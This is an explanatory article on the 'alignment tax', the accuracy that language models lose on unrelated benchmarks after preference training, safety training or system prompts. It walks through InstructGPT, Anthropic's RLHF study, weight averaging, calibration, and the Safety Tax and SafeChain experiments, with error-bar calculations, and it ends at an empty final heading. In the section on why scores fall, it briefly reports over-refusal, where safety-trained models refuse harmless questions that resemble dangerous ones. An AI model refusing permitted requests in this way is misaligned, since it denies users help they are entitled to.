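# Do alignment training and hidden system prompts make language models less accurate on unrelated tasks?

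## What the question means and how an answer is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Companies that offer these models adjust their behavior by training them further or by placing written instructions before the user's text. Each adjustment targets a particular behavior, such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb or keeping answers short. The question is whether these adjustments also make the model less accurate on unrelated tasks, such as algebra, chemistry or factual recall. They sometimes do, but there is no single figure for the loss because its size depends on how the developer makes the change and which tasks are tested.

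### How developers change a model

Developers first pretrain a language model by running a large amount of text through the network and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word well. Most of the model's knowledge of subjects such as history and calculus comes from this stage. The pretrained model can continue a text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. Alignment training is any training after pretraining that is meant to make the model follow instructions, match people's preferences or refuse harmful requests.

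Much of alignment training uses one of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce the desired responses to a set of example prompts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the main model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Safety training is the part of alignment training that teaches a model to refuse or otherwise handle harmful requests, and it can use either method. Developers also apply it to some reasoning models, which they have already trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. All of these stages change the same weights, which the model also uses for unrelated tasks such as algebra, so alignment training could have side effects on those tasks.

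A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider, or a company building on the provider's model, places before the user's message. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, give the example of an instruction to "avoid generating content involving real public figures", which should make the model refuse a user's request for an essay about Taylor Swift. They report that most providers keep their system prompts confidential, that many models are instructed not to reveal them, and that providers can rewrite them quickly, often to patch an embarrassing problem. Several parties may each add instructions without seeing what the others wrote.

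A system prompt does not change a model's weights, so deleting the line that causes a problem immediately restores the earlier model. Training does change the weights, and a developer who goes back to a saved copy of the old ones loses everything the training achieved. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) describes a partial repair, in which editing the weights after fine-tuning moved damaged abilities back towards their original level and kept most of the intended gains.

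A prompt is text that the model's output is conditioned on, whereas training changes what the model produces without a prompt. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) illustrate the difference with a toy case in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. If a prompt contains the numbers 1 to 63, the model gives a very high probability to 64 coming next. If the model is instead trained on that list, it does not give 64 a high probability straight away, although it continues the counting pattern once a sequence begins. The distinction is not quite sharp, since the same researchers also trained a model to behave without a prompt roughly as the original had behaved with one.

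A change is covert when the provider does not tell users about it. Secrecy does not imply bad intent, since Neumann and colleagues list protecting trade secrets and safety measures among the usual reasons for it. But it makes measurement harder, because a user who notices worse answers cannot tell which answers came before the change and which came after.

### The alignment tax

The loss on other tasks has a name, the alignment tax, or safety tax when safety training is the cause. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of it. As a quantity it is simple:

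tax = accuracy after the change − accuracy before the change, on tasks outside the target.

A negative value is a loss. A fall from 80% to 77% is a tax of −3 percentage points, which is a more helpful description than a relative fall of 3.75%. Papers use different sign conventions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the after score from the before score, so a loss is positive. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compute the change as after minus before but use "tax" only for the size of a drop, so a model whose reasoning improves has a tax of zero.

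The definition counts only losses "outside the target". If an instruction demands short answers, shorter answers are its purpose and don't count as a loss, but wrong answers in mathematics do. The size of the loss also depends on which model is used as the "before". *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* starts from the pretrained model, so its figure includes the effects of every later stage, whereas Sun and colleagues start from a finished reasoning model and isolate the effect of safety training. The two figures therefore measure different things, even when they share a name.

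Askell and colleagues' result shows how much a prompt's effect on accuracy depends on the task. They gave language models of many sizes a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing fourteen example conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, and the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy at every size. The researchers add that a small loss from a mild intervention doesn't guarantee a small loss from a more intensive one. That caution seems right. Researchers also shouldn't assume that a loss is unavoidable, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey which concludes that they should measure safety and usefulness together.

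### Four ways a score can fall

A lower score does not by itself show that a model has become less able. Four different things can produce it.

The training may have changed the weights so much that the model can no longer solve the problem under any prompt.

The ability may be intact but unused. A model told to be brief may skip the working that would have led it to the right answer. The possible cost is large: Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, found that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored about 19 points higher on their multiple-choice test when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a way to tell unused ability from lost ability, which is to add a few worked examples or a more careful prompt and see whether the score comes back. If it does, the ability was there all along. If it does not, the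 matter stays open, since a better prompt might still have worked. (The *Guide* keeps the term "alignment tax" for the recoverable case and calls the other "catastrophic forgetting". The definition above covers both.)

Safety training can make a model refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about the chemistry of a toxin. Sun and colleagues call this over-refusal. A grader that checks only for the right answer will mark these refusals as errors. *EvalSafetyGap* reviews evidence that some training after pretraining changes refusals more readily than knowledge or reasoning, though only in selected models and settings. Where that holds, counting refusals separately could show that an apparent loss of knowledge is mostly an increase in refusals.

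Last, the grader may miss a correct answer. Most benchmarks use a short program to find the answer in the model's text. The MMLU-Pro program searches for "answer is" followed by a letter, tries a second pattern if the first fails, and picks an option at random if both fail. Suppose a new style instruction causes 5% of answers to miss both patterns, and 80% of those answers are correct. A random pick from about ten options is right about 10% of the time, so the score falls by 5% × (80 − 10), or 3.5 points, even though the model's answers are as accurate as before.

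These cases affect users differently. A refusal or a careless answer leaves the user worse off, even if the model could have answered well. An answer that the scoring program can't read harms only the measurement, unless the user also relies on a program to read it.

### The tests that recur

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Eight of them come up again and again in work on this subject.

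- MMLU has 14,079 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gave each question four options, so guessing scores 25%.
- MMLU-Pro is its harder successor, with 12,032 questions in 14 fields, up to ten options each, and more need for reasoning.
- GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled non-experts with free use of the web got 34% right and experts 65%. Researchers mostly use the hardest 198 questions, called GPQA Diamond.
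- MATH500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems representative of a larger collection called MATH. It goes back to Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.
- AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) describes the version used for models as one year's 30 problems, each with a single integer as its answer.
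- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems in arithmetic.
- TriviaQA asks trivia questions with short factual answers. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, class it as a fact-seeking test.
- TruthfulQA asks questions to which many people give a popular but false answer. Its makers built it so that larger models would do worse, on the theory that they imitate human error more faithfully.

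The best current models score near the maximum on several of these tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists fifteen models at 87% or more on MMLU-Pro, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) puts GPT-5.5 at 97% on AIME, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several leading developers no longer report MMLU or MATH-500. A model that is much more capable than a test requires can lose some ability and still answer nearly every question, so an unchanged score near the maximum is weak evidence that there was no tax. The problem is less severe for smaller models, and according to *Beyond Benchmarks*, the remaining value of tests like AIME lies in evaluating those models and measuring the effect of new methods.

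### When a difference is more than noise

Any benchmark is a sample from all the questions someone might have asked, and a different sample would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard statistics for this. Write p₁ and p₂ for the accuracies before and after the change, as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of questions. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its chance variation, is

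SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

The observed difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. If that interval includes zero, chance could plausibly account for the difference. The standard error shrinks as the number of questions grows. With both accuracies near 80%, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.5 points on MMLU, 2.5 on MATH500, 4 on GPQA Diamond and 10 on a single year's AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 points.

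Take an invented case. A model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly (80%). The developer changes the system prompt, and the model now answers 385 correctly (77%). The standard error is

√( 0.80 × 0.20/500 + 0.77 × 0.23/500 ) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 points. The interval around the tax of −3 points runs from −8.1 to +2.1, so on this calculation the developer cannot say that anything happened.

But the formula treats the two scores as if they came from two unrelated sets of questions, and here both came from the same 500. Some questions are hard for the model with either prompt, and others are easy with either. That shared difficulty cancels out if one compares the answers question by question, a method called paired comparison. Suppose that 25 questions went from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, while the other 465 came out the same way both times. Call the first number b and the second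 c. Each question then contributes −1, +1 or 0 to the difference, and the standard error of the average is

SE(paired) = √( [ (b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)² ] / n ) = √( [ 35/500 − (15/500)² ] / 500 ) ≈ 0.012.

The interval now runs from −5.3 to −0.7, which excludes zero, so the same two totals are now evidence of a loss. If 65 questions had changed from right to wrong and 50 from wrong to right, the totals would still have been 400 and 385, but the paired interval would have run from −7.2 to +1.2. Because that interval includes zero, the totals would not have been evidence of a loss. Readers can't distinguish these cases from a published pair of percentages, which is a good reason to want the answers to individual questions.

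Some of those 35 reversals would have occurred even with the same prompt, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on two runs. The interval allows for this randomness, but averaging several answers to each question makes the interval narrower. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. For a model with accuracy near 50%, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing together with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. The same quantities determine how many questions an experiment needs.

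Published confidence intervals may well be too narrow. Miller shows that when questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, the correct standard error can be three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

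A narrow interval also doesn't show what caused the difference. Wang and colleagues tried 24 prompt styles on the same questions and found that scores moved by 4 to 5% on MMLU and by about 2% on their own test, MMLU-Pro. In Askell and colleagues' experiment, formatting changed the Lambada scores far more than the prompt under study did. Editing a system prompt can therefore move a score by a few points simply because the wording is different, whatever the new wording tells the model to do.

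## Training on human preferences: the early chat models

In December 2021, Askell and colleagues measured the alignment tax only for two mild interventions. One was a long prompt, and the other was training that made a model behave without the prompt much as it had with it. Both the prompted model and the trained model lost a little accuracy on Lambada. Neither result showed how RLHF would affect accuracy.

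### InstructGPT: losses and a partial repair

OpenAI published a detailed answer in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, March 2022). The researchers started with GPT-3, a pretrained model, in versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and turned it into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good responses to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 such prompts.
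2. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train the model that predicts preferences, called the reward model.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the weights to raise the scores.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But scores on several public benchmarks fell after plain RLHF. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in each prompt (the "few-shot" setting). F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of a reference answer, and BLEU does something similar for translations. Both range from 0 to 100.

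| Few-shot test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | Plain RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, counting and comparing facts in a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

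The fall of almost 18 points on SQuAD v2 is far too large to be noise, because the test has 11,873 questions. But accuracy at labeling the sentiment of film reviews stayed at 94.4%, and the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 28% to about 75%.

To repair the losses, the team kept training the model on ordinary pretraining text while RLHF went on. The training then maximized the average of

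r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + γ log π(z),

where x is a prompt, y the model's response, z a passage of pretraining text, and r the reward model's score. π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current model and the supervised model give to a text. The β term is called the KL penalty. It lowers the reward when the model drifts towards responses that the supervised model would have found unlikely. The γ term rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well. Plain RLHF sets γ to zero, and InstructGPT used 27.8, with eight pretraining examples for every response that the reward model scored. This roughly doubled the training time.

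Strengthening the KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting point, did not restore the lost performance on SQuAD and DROP. The researchers tested this on the smallest model, raising the penalty's coefficient, β, to a hundred times its usual value and using GPT-3 itself as the anchor. The reward also dropped sharply. A plausible reason for the failure is that the penalty acts only on responses to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities those prompts rarely require, such as translating French.

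Adding the pretraining text removed most of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD and translation. In their scores, the SQuAD gap had closed when the prompt contained worked examples, but was still 4.5 points without them. Adding the text also undid some of the gain in truthfulness, which fell from about 75% to 71%.

GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP without worked examples, and supervised fine-tuning lowered the score to 15.8 before any reinforcement learning. The same supervised model matched GPT-3 once the prompt included a few worked passages, so the ability was intact. Part of the fall may come from the scoring. If the reference answer is "25 to 44" and the model writes "It was people aged 25 to 44", only three of its seven words match, so the correct answer gets an F1 score of 60 out of 100. A model trained on helpful, conversational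 responses may well write more answers of this kind. This can't fully explain the lower score of the model trained with plain RLHF, because worked examples did not bring its DROP score back to GPT-3's level.

### Whether larger models escape the cost

A month later, Anthropic reported nearly the opposite result in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on crowdworkers' preferences. Their answer to whether this had compromised the models' capabilities was "an almost-categorical no" for large models.

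"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports average accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag and TriviaQA. The small models lost accuracy after RLHF. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters gained accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples and stayed level when it contained some. This suggests that RLHF mostly made the larger models better at recognizing what a question asked for, which worked examples would have shown them anyway. RLHF also improved the coding performance of models already fine-tuned on Python code.

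TriviaQA was the exception, with no gain in accuracy from RLHF even in the large models. This exception is not visible in an average over seven tests, but it matters here because TriviaQA comes closest to plain factual recall.

Bai and colleagues connect the effect of size to earlier evidence that larger models are less prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities during training on something new. They warn that studying only small models could mislead. But size can't be the full explanation, because InstructGPT's losses didn't shrink as the models grew. Plain RLHF lowered few-shot SQuAD scores by about 11 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter version, 10 for the 6-billion version, and 18 for the 175-billion version.

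The choice of tests accounts for some of the disagreement, since Anthropic's seven included no translation and nothing like SQuAD. But the results also differed on HellaSwag, which both teams used. Scores fell under OpenAI's plain RLHF and rose for Anthropic's large models. Anthropic's team did no supervised fine-tuning on human-written responses, and in OpenAI's results that stage alone lowered the HellaSwag score by five points. (The comparison is approximate because OpenAI started RLHF from a more lightly fine-tuned model than the one in the table.) So supervised fine-tuning may have caused a good part of the losses attributed to RLHF.

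### Averaging the weights from before and after

Both teams mainly compared finished models. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, tracked performance losses during training. They first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model with three billion parameters, to follow instructions. They used this fine-tuned model as their baseline, so the alignment tax they measured covers only the preference stage.

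In each round of training, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts. The researchers used a reward model to select the best response to each prompt, then fine-tuned the model on those responses. Over ten rounds, the reward rose while scores on reading comprehension and translation kept falling. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so a developer who stopped early and tested only common sense would have reported that the training improved accuracy.

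The researchers then compared ways to limit the damage. The simplest was to average the two sets of weights:

θ = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁,

where θ₀ stands for the weights before RLHF and θ₁ for the weights after it. If a particular weight was 0.50 before and 0.70 after, α = 0.5 gives 0.60. Setting α to 0 restores the old model and setting it to 1 keeps the new one. Values in between trade reward against benchmark scores, and a developer can try many of them without training again.

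At the same reward, averaging preserved benchmark scores better than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights. Lin and colleagues also tried OpenAI's remedy of mixing in pretraining text. Even with four times as much pretraining text as preference data, mixing beat averaging only on reading comprehension and did worse on common sense and translation. They suggest that the pretraining text they used was too small a fraction of the original 1.2 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) to cover every ability.

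They argue that averaging the two networks works because the models rely on partly different features of a text, and the average can use both sets, so it fails less often. Averaging should help most where the two kinds of task need the same things, such as a good representation of individual words, which a network builds in its lowest layers. Consistent with this, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved when they averaged only the lowest 8 of the model's 26 layers.

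They therefore let α differ between blocks of layers and tried the method on Zephyr-7B-β, a public chat model. Reading comprehension rose from 37.5 to 38.9, translation from 36.6 to 37.2, and common sense by 0.2 points. The model's win rate against GPT-4, judged by GPT-4 itself, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small and have no error bars, and the researchers say their method does not eliminate the tax.

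Their recommendation of α = 0.2 is harder to interpret. They say this value reduces the tax without lowering reward. By the formula above, it would keep only a fifth of what RLHF changed, which would probably lower reward, so 0.2 may instead refer to the share of the older weights.

*Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) later applied weight merging to a related problem. It starts from finished chat models and merges their weights to balance helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It uses the term "alignment tax" only for pretrained abilities that a model loses in its first round of alignment.

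### GPT-4: accuracy and calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of exams written for people. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that the training had not substantially changed the model's capability. The comparison leaves out free-response questions, on which the RLHF model would probably have had an advantage because it was better at following instructions.

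Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. The quantitative part of the GRE, a test for graduate admissions, rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. But these exams are short. The SAT percentages correspond to 53 and 50 correct answers out of 58, and the standard error of that difference is about 6 percentage points, so the drop is no evidence that RLHF damaged GPT-4's mathematics. The flat average is more informative, though it could hide gains and losses that cancel out.

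As well as getting accurate answers, it helps users to know which answers to trust. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 assigned a probability of about 0.96 to its chosen answer on medical licensing questions, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

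After RLHF, GPT-4 could answer about as many questions as before, but its calibration was worse. On part of MMLU, OpenAI found that the pretrained model's confidence closely tracked its accuracy and that the RLHF model's confidence did so much less well. Whether to call this an alignment tax is debatable, since Askell and colleagues had listed calibration as part of honesty, which alignment was supposed to improve.

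The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/n) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|,

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k and n the total. Zero is perfect. The measure has a blind spot. A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% right scores a perfect zero, although its confidence is useless for telling good answers from bad.

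Calibration also depends on how the model's confidence is measured. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) tested chat models trained with human feedback and found that the probabilities GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stated in words were better calibrated than their internal probabilities. Some of the information that RLHF seems to destroy may therefore still be recoverable by asking the model.

Preference training does not always make calibration worse. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares models after supervised fine-tuning with models after PPO. When Llama3-8B answered CommonsenseQA questions directly, PPO raised its accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% and reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.208 to 0.173. For Mistral-7B on the same test, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose slightly, from 0.163 to 0.177. Llama's improvement may just reflect its extra correct answers, because an overconfident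 model becomes better calibrated whenever its accuracy rises and its confidence stays the same.

A version of PPO designed to curb overconfidence cut Llama's ECE on that test to 0.046, with accuracy at 77.0%. Preference training therefore doesn't have to produce poor calibration. These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the baseline here is a supervised model, while OpenAI's was a pretrained one.

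### The same training, two different models

More recent work shows how much the result depends on the model. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. They froze the original network and trained only one added layer, so they could blend the model's predictions with and without that layer. A blending strength of 0 gives the supervised model, 1 gives the DPO-trained model, and 2 exaggerates the effect of the training. The scores are percentages.

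| Test | Model | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0 | 60.7 | 54.7 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 82.2 | 72.7 | 65.5 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.8 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4 | 70.4 | 69.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3 | 56.9 | 61.1 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4 | 58.4 | 61.1 |

At normal strength, Qwen lost 9.5 points on GSM8K and Llama gained 3.6. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error is about 1.6 points for Qwen's change and 1.9 for Llama's. Qwen's loss is clearly real, but Llama's gain is borderline. Zhu and colleagues write that reasoning declines "slightly" as alignment improves. That understates Qwen's loss and is wrong for Llama at normal strength. TruthfulQA scores rose for both models, so a developer who checked only truthfulness would have missed Qwen's loss in arithmetic.

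Why the models differ is unclear. Qwen began with a much higher arithmetic score, so it had more to lose. The researchers also chose the training settings separately for each model, so the two were not trained identically. They tested without worked examples, so some of Qwen's lost points could be correct answers in a form the scoring program did not recognize.

In conversation, at least, the researchers found a loss that rewording a request could reverse. As they increased the strength, Qwen's score for the second turn of a dialogue fell from 7.0 to 5.6 out of 10. In one example, the model solved a puzzle about colored cars in a company parking lot. When it was then asked to list the car colors from last to first, it listed popular car colors in general, starting with black and white. It gave the right order when the researchers added "According to the above passage" to the request. The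 preference data had contained only single-turn exchanges. After an extra round of supervised training on longer conversations, the second-turn score at double strength was 7.1.

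## Teaching reasoning models to refuse

Safety training may conflict with how a reasoning model works, because the model relies on long reasoning and a refusal can be a single sentence. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested whether teaching such a model to refuse harmful requests makes it worse at mathematics and science. In their main experiment, scores fell by an average of 31 points with one set of refusals, but by 7 with another.

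### A thousand refusals

Huang and colleagues followed a simplified version of the process the Chinese company DeepSeek used to make its reasoning model R1, with reasoning training first and safety training second. They downloaded an existing reasoning model, s1.1-32B, instead of doing the reasoning training themselves. Other researchers had made that model by fine-tuning Qwen-32B-instruct, a 32-billion-parameter chat model, on examples of long reasoning.

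They then fine-tuned all of the model's weights on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. They made five passes through the set at a learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) of 0.00005. This took 10 to 15 minutes on eight high-end processors.

They ran this training separately with two datasets. They built the first, DirectRefusal, by adding the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", before each of a set of existing refusals. The second was a sample from SafeChain, a dataset of responses from a larger reasoning model that wrote out its reasoning before each one. In one SafeChain example, a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations. The response covers why someone might ask, the relevant law and the harm that could follow before declining.

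To measure safety, the researchers asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and used a classifier to count the harmful answers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct (before reasoning training) | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B (before safety training) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
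| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training had made the model much more accurate and much less safe. DirectRefusal nearly eliminated the harmful answers but halved average accuracy. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points.

After DirectRefusal training, the model scored 48.8% on MATH500, below the 65.2% scored by Qwen-32B-instruct, the chat model from which it was made. So the refusal training took away more accuracy than the reasoning training had added. A chat model without reasoning training still works through a problem briefly before answering, and the retrained model may no longer do even that.

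Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two more 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, LIMO and a DeepSeek model made by training a Qwen model on R1's output. This time they measured accuracy only on GPQA.

| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after DirectRefusal | GPQA after SafeChain | Harmful answers before | Harmful after DirectRefusal | Harmful after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
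| DeepSeek 32B | 55.56 | 40.40 | 54.55 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO 32B | 49.49 | 34.85 | 41.41 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

DirectRefusal cost both models about 15 points. SafeChain cost the DeepSeek model only one point, which the researchers tentatively put down to the data's origin, since another DeepSeek model had written it. (Later work tested that idea directly.)

The results do not all fit Huang and colleagues' conclusion that there seems to be an "unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety. LIMO lost 8.1 points of accuracy after training on SafeChain and became no safer. The DeepSeek model's rate of harmful answers fell by 8.6 points with almost no measured loss of accuracy. The experiment also covers only supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used to align R1.

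### Which losses exceed chance

The paper gives one score for each model on each test, without error bars. The standard error formula for two separate scores gives a rough check. Take GPQA, where the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 198, the size of the Diamond subset. The s1.1-32B model got 116 right before safety training and 102 after SafeChain. The standard error of the difference is

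√( 0.586 × 0.414/198 + 0.515 × 0.485/198 ) ≈ 0.050,

or 5.0 points. The fall of 7.1 points is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. The same calculation for all three tests gives:

| Test | Questions | Fall after DirectRefusal | In standard errors | Fall after SafeChain | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 26.7 points (8 problems) | 2.4 | 10.0 points (3 problems) | 0.8 |
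| GPQA | 198 | 23.2 points (46 questions) | 4.8 | 7.1 points (14 questions) | 1.4 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 42.8 points (214 problems) | 16.7 | 4.2 points (21 problems) | 2.2 |

The DirectRefusal losses are too large to be explained by chance in which questions were chosen. After the same training, the DeepSeek and LIMO models' GPQA scores also fell by about three standard errors each.

The evidence against SafeChain is much weaker. Accuracy on AIME24 fell from 40% to 30%, a difference of only three problems. Only the MATH500 result passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it barely does. The overall loss of 7.1 points is an average that weights the three tests equally, so the 30 AIME problems count as much as the 500 in MATH500. That average has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and its confidence interval includes zero.

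Still, all three of s1.1-32B's scores fell. Across the tests' 728 questions combined, its correct answers dropped from 586 to 548, a fall of 5.2 percentage points or about 2.4 standard errors. SafeChain probably reduced the model's accuracy, though perhaps by less than the headline figure. The DeepSeek model answered two fewer of GPQA's 198 questions correctly after SafeChain, which is too small a difference to be evidence of a loss.

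A paired comparison of the individual answers could show whether a drop in accuracy is statistically significant. On GPQA, the drop of 14 correct answers would be significant if no more than 52 of the 198 answers had switched between right and wrong. The comparison wouldn't show how much the result depends on the particular training run, though. A second run on the same 1,000 examples in a different order might produce a somewhat better or worse model.

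### The dispute over SafeChain

Huang and colleagues present their result as contradicting *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the dataset. *SafeChain* reported that training on the dataset made models safer and preserved their performance on six tests of mathematics and programming, with improvements on some.

The two teams used the dataset very differently.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
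|---|---|---|
| Models | DeepSeek 7B and 8B | s1.1, DeepSeek and LIMO, all 32B |
| Training examples | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Share with harmless prompts | 55% | none |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 5 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 |
| Tests of accuracy | GSM8K, MATH500, AIME24 and three programming tests | AIME24, GPQA and MATH500 |

The harmless prompts are probably an important difference between the two studies. In the full dataset, 22,112 of the 40,000 examples contain long reasoning about an acceptable request, followed by a helpful answer. Huang and colleagues kept only plainly worded harmful requests and trained with a learning rate five times as high. Either choice could have made the damage worse, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell which one mattered.

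The two teams got similar results on MATH500, the only mathematics test large enough to be informative. Jiang and colleagues' 8B model fell 3.4 points after SafeChain training, from 86.6% to 83.2%, and Huang and colleagues' model fell 4.2 points. The 3.4-point loss is about 1.5 standard errors, so it may be noise, but it doesn't support the statement that SafeChain preserved performance "on all benchmarks". Jiang and colleagues' 7B model barely changed, going from 83.4% to 83.6%.

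The reported improvements are doubtful for a different reason. On AIME24, the 8B model rose from 16.7% to 43.3%, or from 5 problems to 13. But the same model without any safety training scored 53.3% in *SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) and 47.5% in *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), so the starting score of 16.7% is surprisingly low. Jiang and colleagues always took the model's most probable next word, while Lee and colleagues sampled words with some randomness, as the model's default settings do. A reasoning model that always takes the most probable word can get stuck repeating itself, a problem that Jiang and colleagues mention but corrected for only on the programming tests. If this happened on AIME24, SafeChain may have stopped the repetition without making the model better at mathematics.

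A similar doubt applies to programming. The 7B model's score on HumanEval rose from 39.0% to 63.4% after training on SafeChain. But it rose almost as much, to 62.2%, after training on short answers that GPT-3.5, an older chat model, wrote to the same prompts, so the long reasoning in SafeChain can't be what caused the gain. Perhaps both sets of responses taught the model to format its code so that the scoring program could run it.

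Baselines vary between the other papers too. Huang and colleagues report a GPQA score of 55.6% for the untrained DeepSeek 32B model, while Jeung and colleagues report 66.2%. This 10.6-point gap is larger than any loss that Huang and colleagues attribute to SafeChain on the same test. Comparing a trained model from one paper with an untrained model from another would therefore not show the effect of the training.

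### What later tests found

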